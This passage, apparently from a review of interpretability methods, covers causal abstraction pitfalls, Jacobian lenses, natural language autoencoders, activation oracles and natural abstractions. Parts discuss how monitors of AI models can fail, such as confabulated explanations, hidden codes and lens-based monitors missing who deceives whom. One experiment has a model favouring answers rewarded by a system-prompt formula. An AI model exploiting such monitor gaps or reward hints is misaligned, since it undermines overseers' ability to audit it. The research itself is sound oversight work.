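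The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But the map, not the circuit, combined Y₁ and Y₂ when it converted them back.

### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested them first on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps such as rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, as if the variables were no longer there. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

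Sutter and colleagues then tested a language task on Pythia, a family of small open models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the two smallest models after training, though less well. Those two models never learned the task.

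The theorem doesn't cover these results, because a random network breaks its fifth assumption. A plausible explanation is that the map itself learned the task. The search trained the map on the correct names, and a random network still responds differently to different activations, so a flexible enough map can learn which activation produces which name.

This is the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows any map can fit almost any algorithm, but one who allows only linear maps has to assume that the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what she wants to find out. Some small networks don't store them that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction.

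### Matches through unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe matches that link two directions the network does not connect. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. A *parasite feature* combines the two so that the first appears to control the second.

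Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose this neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Another number, n, determines the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −1 for each. The two activations are then (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

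We can also swap the coordinate along the direction halfway between the two axes. Copying it from "the woman" into "the man" adds 3 to both values, which gives (0, 2) and makes the verb plural. The subject's gender now seems to control the verb's number, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

This is also possible in real networks without an artificial neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has both kinds of direction and the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first kind. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the model favour singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, a rule that no competent English model should follow.

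Their second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is reasonable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, since 7 + 4 is more than 9. If a language model has a "carry" variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two of the dimensions, and copying the value then changed the tens digit much as the algorithm predicted.

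They moved activations to different points in the plane of those two dimensions and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In a normal run, therefore, having a carry did not move the activation in the direction that changes the answer. By contrast, for subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

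They also deleted the two dimensions, and the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not use those two dimensions to add, but it is not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

Many sparse features also have different input and output sides, such as the one that is active on tourism and promotes the names of destinations. The network itself links the two sides of these features, whereas only the researcher's map links those of a parasite feature.

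### Stricter tests

One response to these problems is to limit the map's complexity and see how the score changes. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned. The linear map's score therefore reflected something about the model that the complex map's score did not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring the simpler map. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

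Another response is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the non-linear map failed because it had learned about particular names rather than a general variable. This test is less helpful for detecting parasite features, which worked on held-out examples of the same tasks. That takes other evidence, such as the layout of the inputs or the effect of deleting the proposed variable.

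A middling score may come from an algorithm that is slightly wrong everywhere or from one that is right for only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep the inputs that the model answers correctly and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted results. They then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

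In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C" and began with an algorithm that had only one variable, the final answer. An early position in the network matched this variable with 78 per cent accuracy. In nearly all the inputs where the match was good, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was the same as C. The position therefore held C, and the algorithm needed a separate variable for "A and B". Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula. It also ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers but takes different steps.

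On a harder task, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. Li and colleagues tested whether the model finds the answer through a variable for the statement's position in the list. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were linked. The variable worked for the first three statements and the last one but not for the six in between. A classifier using sparse features picked out new inputs on which accuracy was 98 per cent.

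A high score within a group can also be uninformative. When Li and colleagues looked for a variable that holds the language spoken in a city, accuracy was 14.3 per cent overall but about 98 per cent within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so the swap would pass even if the swapped part had nothing to do with language. The method also needs someone to propose an algorithm first, and Li and colleagues have tried it mainly on algorithms with a single variable.

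### Implementing and explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept most of the dilemma. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, made similar arguments that simple definitions of computation would let almost any physical object implement almost any program. A common reply was that the object's causes and effects must also mirror the program's. The theorem suggests that even this requirement is not enough if the mapping between object and program is unrestricted.

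They still define implementation through causal abstraction, relative to a chosen class of maps. Even a very complicated map gives a researcher control, since she can use it to set Y₂ and get the output she expects. In this minimal sense, the circuit that stores the final answer in d₂ implements the three-step algorithm.

But they deny that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than just explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, she should also manage it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A description that relies on a contrived map gives little reason to expect this, because the map may not extend to arrows. A later section covers how well causal variables predict behaviour.

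Geiger, Harding and Icard also list conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for the task, and the state must be able to be wrong. The carry feature in Llama passes the swap test but appears to fail the second condition.

This defence makes the definition consistent, but a researcher can't use interchange-intervention accuracy alone to judge whether a map is too contrived, because that now depends on what she wants to explain.

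### Several descriptions that fit

Even with a sensible map, more than one description may pass. Méloux and colleagues found this by exhaustive search in tiny networks, and something similar happens in larger ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which are small subsets of a network's components and connections that can perform a task largely on their own. The task was to copy from earlier in the text, so that "A B C D … A B C" should lead to "D". They varied how common the tokens were and ran an automatic search three times for each of five conditions in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

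Circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others, even though the circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common tokens also worked. The different connections may not mean that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways, since repeated searches under the same condition also returned different connections.

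Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The tests detected the difference in the six networks that used separate components for the two rules. The result also depends on how strictly researchers evaluate a circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences.

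In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should expect this. Evidence narrows the possible explanations to several that fit it equally well, and only a new kind of test can separate them. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, a researcher can conclude that this change affects refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found the only refusal mechanism or that it will respond the same way to a new jailbreak.

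Sun and Toneva avoid choosing among the descriptions. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without writing down what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. No one can check every network, so they estimate the answer in four steps:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. The variant should keep the original's interpretation.
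2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.
4. Calculate the score, which is 1 if a network's own variant is closer half the time, as chance would predict, and 0 if it is always closer.

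They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

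Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete a sentence with the right name. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, a researcher could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one with the same interpretation. But the researcher must first know which parts of each network don't matter for the task, and Sun and Toneva relied on the earlier circuit studies for this. An auditor also can't learn from a high score what the shared interpretation is.

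### Who proposes the algorithm?

Causal abstraction can establish whether a proposed description fits a network, given a set of interventions and a limit on the map between the two. This is more than a probe can establish, and a failed match rules out a specific claim. However, the test doesn't determine which description to propose.

In the four-state example, a researcher might propose that the model has a variable for "harmful request" and refuses whenever it is true. This hypothesis would fail even without a swap, because the model answers the disguised bomb request and refuses the Python question. She would learn from the low score that her description is wrong, but not that the model reacts to the word "kill". She could test that explanation only after she had thought of it or a search program had generated it.

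## What can be read when the model's outputs are themselves words?

Researchers can sometimes find an explanation to test in a language model's vocabulary. The model outputs words and parts of words, so a direction that makes it more likely to write "kill" already has a name, unlike the output-defined categories in earlier sections.

### Reading a layer before the last

The *logit lens* applies W_U, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into logits, to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It then lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works fairly well near the end of the network, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Earlier layers represent things in different coordinates, so the lists stop making sense there.

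The *tuned lens* adds a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output distribution. But it tends to predict the final answer before the model has computed it. If a model has to work out that an animal is a spider before it can answer "8", an activation halfway through may represent only "spider". The map can still predict "8" from that activation, because it was trained on the model's outputs and the model usually answers "8" to such prompts.

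Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic in July 2026. It estimates which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if the activation changed slightly. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. E is an average over these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is one square matrix per layer. The readout for an activation h is

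lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W_U. A researcher reads the tokens at the top of the list. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. Each token also gets its own direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector, which is the matching row of W_U J_ℓ.

### Why the lens uses an average

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with whatever that prompt requires the model to do with the concept. Suppose a small step along a "spider" direction changes three logits as follows.

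| The prompt asks for | "spider" | "8" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The animal's name** | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Its number of legs** | +0.3 | +0.9 | 0 |
| **What its web is made of** | +0.3 | 0 | +0.9 |
| **Average** | +0.53 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Someone who looked only at the second prompt would name the direction "8". Averaged across prompts, "spider" ranks first because the direction affects the concept's own name repeatedly, while its other effects depend on the question.

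*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a version of Stein's lemma to relate this average to the best linear prediction of the model's later states. Under the lemma, a function's average slope equals the slope of its best-fitting line if the inputs are normally distributed. For f(x) = x³ and standard normal inputs, both slopes are 3. If x is always −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Real activations are not normally distributed, so an averaged Jacobian and a fitted linear map can give different readouts.

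The average also favours some directions over others. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens preferentially finds what they call coherent features. These are, roughly, directions along which small changes grow as they pass through the network, consistently across states. A direction's large effects could cancel out in the average if they vary from context to context, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

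### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized Anthropic model. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the readout included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To find out whether the model was using this word, they measured how much of the activation lay along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts. They left the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

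This is similar to an interchange intervention, but the directions come from general text. Distributed alignment search trains its map to make swaps succeed, whereas nobody trained the J-lens to make the spider swap work.

The swap was tested on 50 two-step questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

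Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6" directly, by about 17 per cent at the median. This suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the answer. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained a little of "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

Other tests gave similar results. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout at successive layers showed 21, then 42, then 49. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to end a couplet with "fight", replacing the planned rhyme with "light" also changed the word before it, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

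### A small part of the activation

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors, defining the *J-space* as all the sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space closest to that activation. This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

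To test how much this small part matters, they built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about each concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part. In one task, the model chose an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five answers. The other task used 90 two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer ranked first.

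| What they swapped | Naming an item | Answering in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| **J-lens vectors** | 88% | 60% |
| **J-space part of the concept vector** | 59% | 61% |
| **Remainder of the concept vector** | 5% | 28% |
| **Remainder, with the J-space held fixed** | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance in the first task and 10 to 15 per cent in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

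Some processing bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, describes these as two routes for using the same fact.

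In another test, the model had to continue a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers had no effect on the breaks. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the readout and it answered 46. A swap then changed the answer to 65.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. It hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text it wrote.

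These findings led Gurnee and colleagues to compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness in which many mental processes share a small store of information. AXRLab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that the paper's definition drops most of the theory's requirements except those that come with being reportable, and that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues accept the point about the logit lens, but say it captures the structure less reliably, especially in earlier layers. The swap results don't depend on the comparison with consciousness.

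*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to two models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Treating the loop as one long transformer and differentiating its final state produced a lens that failed on both models. A set of lenses made by differentiating other states worked, and changing activations along their token directions altered the models' answers as predicted. Researchers who use the lens on a new architecture therefore have to repeat the causal tests, because a readout alone could mislead them.

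### Concepts without a token

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues tried building vectors for longer phrases but expect others can improve on their methods. A variant called the R-lens changes the rules for calculating effects backwards through the network, which can alter the directions that stand out in early layers. But *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens uses the same vocabulary as the J-lens.

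Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens can't read such content that far from the output. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some readouts.

A list of words also lacks grammar. "The assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" could produce the same readout, although only the first should worry an auditor. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records who does what. Interventions there did not affect how the models assigned roles, although steering along the same directions slightly changed two of the three models' reports about roles. The paper concludes that a monitor based on the lens would detect the model's reports about roles rather than the assignments it uses.

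### Describing an activation in sentences

Sentences can express roles and longer phrases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to translate between activations and English. Both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a short explanation, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

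L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation and AR(z) is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

The fraction of variance explained is 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where L is the autoencoder's error, h is an activation, and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. For three Claude models, the reported fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8.

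The loss doesn't require the text z to be readable. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude, and they later penalised it for drifting from that style. In some early runs without this imitation training, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To check the finished autoencoders for a hidden code, they tried paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

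This loss, like a standard sparse autoencoder's, rewards rebuilding the activation and doesn't depend on the model's outputs. The J-space results make this a practical concern. If a part of the activation with less than a tenth of the variance can have most of the effect on an answer, an explanation that recovers 70 per cent of the variance could in principle miss that part.

Natural language autoencoders also take much more compute than the J-lens, which needs one matrix multiplication per readout. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each explanation requires generating about 500 tokens.

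### From rabbit to mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended its second line with "rabbit".

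1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one activation from the other.
3. They scaled up this difference and added it to the model's own activation at the end of the first line.

The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5 when the autoencoder read from a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

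Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem with an edit that didn't mention any particular answer. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the setup is fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

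### Invented details

The explanations often include false details. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for themes and check them by other methods.

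The reconstruction score is little help in spotting a false claim. Deleting true claims from an explanation increased the error more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Deleting false claims related to the text also increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is to be expected if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to find the activation, in which case the reconstructor would do just as well if the second were false or missing.

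Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released autoencoder. He scored each explanation by how closely the autoencoder's reconstructor could rebuild the real activation from it. The right explanation scored higher than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When he changed one claim in each explanation to something false, the original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 35 cases), which is statistically compatible with guessing.

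A human reader should find the task harder because, unlike the judge, they can't compare each text with the real activation. But Denamganaï treated the autoencoder's own explanations as true, and any mistakes in them would make the comparison less reliable. The altered claims were also only about the conversation, which anyone can check. An auditor most needs to verify claims about what the model plans or intends, and neither Denamganaï nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test those against a known answer.

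More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. That paper attributes the problem partly to asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and 1 equally well, and another fits a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so both explanations earn the same reward. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which instead models the full distribution of activations that fit an explanation. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

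Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with several extensions, some of which use more than one layer and position. Mossing also worked on the original method. Their evaluations include auditing tasks, such as noticing when a hint has misled a model. Scores on every evaluation improved early in training, but longer training could lower scores on some auditing tasks.

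### Asking questions of an activation

An *activation oracle* answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, and the researcher puts one activation into each placeholder (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training took only 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 processor-hours, on a newer type of processor, for a 70-billion-parameter model.

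The researcher's question supplies the concept, as labels do for a probe, but a new question doesn't need new labelled examples. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question changed scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up story about memorable brand names. They consider an unprompted explanation stronger evidence, because it can't be a guess based on the question. A negative answer can also mislead, because retraining can leave an oracle unable to report a concept that other methods can find in the activation.

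An oracle might also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text. For the question about killing a Python process, it could correctly report that the user wants to stop a program without revealing how the model interpreted "kill". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared such tools with a model given only the input text and found that on some tasks the activations added nothing.

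*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends tests that are hard to pass from the text alone. It also suggests training a second model the same way, but on the text instead of the activations. If this model does equally well, the oracle is no better than the second model for monitoring, though it could still show which activation contains a piece of information. The same doubt applies to natural language autoencoders, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a language model with the full input to do well on most of their tests.

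### Does the word mean the same thing inside the model?

The J-lens shows that a direction makes a token more likely on average. We need evidence from other tasks to tell whether the model uses that direction as a reader would use the word. If the direction for "China" means China, swapping it in for "France" should change the answers to questions about the capital, the main language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues made such swaps for countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

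Swaps worked best for countries, which is good support for reading those words in their ordinary sense. They worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because its internal representation of a number does not line up with the token. Overall, swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

The word can also name something the model isn't about to write. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the readout included the English word "big". Swapping the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". The English token was therefore a reasonable name for the concept, even though the model answered in Chinese.

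For other words, the only support is that they appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the model before it was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the model's failure, rather than the instruction itself, makes "damn" appear, so we can't assume that it expresses annoyance at having failed. They tentatively call it a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking.

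An intervention can also leave the meaning of an activation unclear. After the edit from "rewarded" to "penalised", the model gave more odd numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. The edit could change the model's choice in the same way in any of these cases, so the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it should be called a belief.

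## Do models and people share the same concepts?

A label such as "belief about the reward" can be right only if the model has something close to what people mean by a belief. If models divide up the world much as people do, states that people label alike will also have similar effects on the model's output over a wide range of continuations. Abstractions based on the output space and those based on human concepts would then pick out nearly the same categories. If models divide the world differently, a human label is at best a rough translation, and people would have to learn some new concepts to share a vocabulary with the model.

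### Natural latents

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world itself determines many concepts, so very different minds in the same environment will form roughly the same ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites as everyday evidence that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks.

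But two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that rule this out. They consider a *latent*, meaning a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, and call it natural over two observations if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
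- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough by itself to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. We can find it by measuring any small region, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can work out its value from whatever latent Bob uses. They also prove that only natural latents give her this guarantee.

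For example, suppose a factory has four machines. Machines 1 and 2 make red beads, machines 3 and 4 make blue ones, and every bead is equally likely to be round or square. Each box holds beads from one machine. Alice and Bob see two beads from a box, and the colours always match. Alice explains this by the box's colour, and Bob by the machine's number. Alice's latent is natural because either bead is enough to tell the box's colour, and the shapes are independent. Bob's isn't, because a red bead could come from machine 1 or 2. Bob's number determines Alice's colour, but not the other way round.

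The proof follows the same reasoning. Bob's latent must include everything the two beads have in common, or the beads would still be correlated once he knew the latent. Both beads contain information about the colour, so his latent must contain it too. For the converse, Bob could use the whole first bead as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be readable from the first bead alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone.

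A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose machines 1 and 3 now make 90 per cent round beads, and machines 2 and 4 only 10 per cent. Two beads from a red box are both round 41 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if their shapes were independent, so colour no longer satisfies mediation. The machine's number still satisfies it, but Alice and Bob can't work out the number from a single bead each. If they each have a handful of 500 beads instead, both can identify the machine almost for certain, so its number is an approximate natural latent.

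The theorem also covers approximate cases. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results can differ if the coin is nearly fair, so the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

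These guarantees are narrower than the hypothesis. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into two observations, and their latents must fully explain how the observations are related. Temperature and a coin's bias are also easier cases than "harmful request". The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short or easy to find. An auditor looking for Alice's latent in a network's activations could still face the problem of overly flexible maps from causal abstraction.

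### The case for alien concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI risk, to this hypothesis. He thinks Yudkowsky rejects it, and quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth argues that if Yudkowsky is right, an advanced system could not reliably represent the meaning of human instructions, and interpretability would find only weak correlations that fail in new situations. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically correct.

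Yudkowsky takes a less sweeping position himself in a reply to the post. He expects an AI to share some concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. One example is "easy to understand", which depends on what takes a person effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He also counts human values and corrigibility (accepting correction) as reflective. On this view, finding the concept of an electron in a network would be little evidence about whether it shares the concepts that matter most for safety.

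A commenter in the same discussion objects that an AI needs a good model of human values to predict what people do, so those concepts should appear in it. The commenter adds that this gives no reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble human values.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (Gao, 2023) argues that even a concept that looks human may be the wrong one. People have some procedure for judging whether an object is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. To predict what people write, a language model needs to model this procedure, including its mistakes. The concept of what is actually a tree is much less useful for that. Training on human feedback doesn't remove the problem, because someone who can't tell a papier-mâché tree from a real one will reward the model equally for both. Similarly, a probe trained on labels from people who were fooled learns "looks like a tree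 to the labellers".

The model may still represent the difference in the part of its computation that predicts what will really happen, but translating from there could take a lot of work. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person understands that we want to know whether there is a tree, but still has to find it among the molecules. He expects translation to take more work as models become more capable and their way of describing the world moves further from ours. He mainly hopes that "actually a tree" will be useful to the model, or easy to derive from what it uses. That amounts to hoping that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for the concepts we need.

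### Do models agree with each other?

If the world determines which concepts are useful, separately trained models should become more alike as they improve. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) predicts this even for models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

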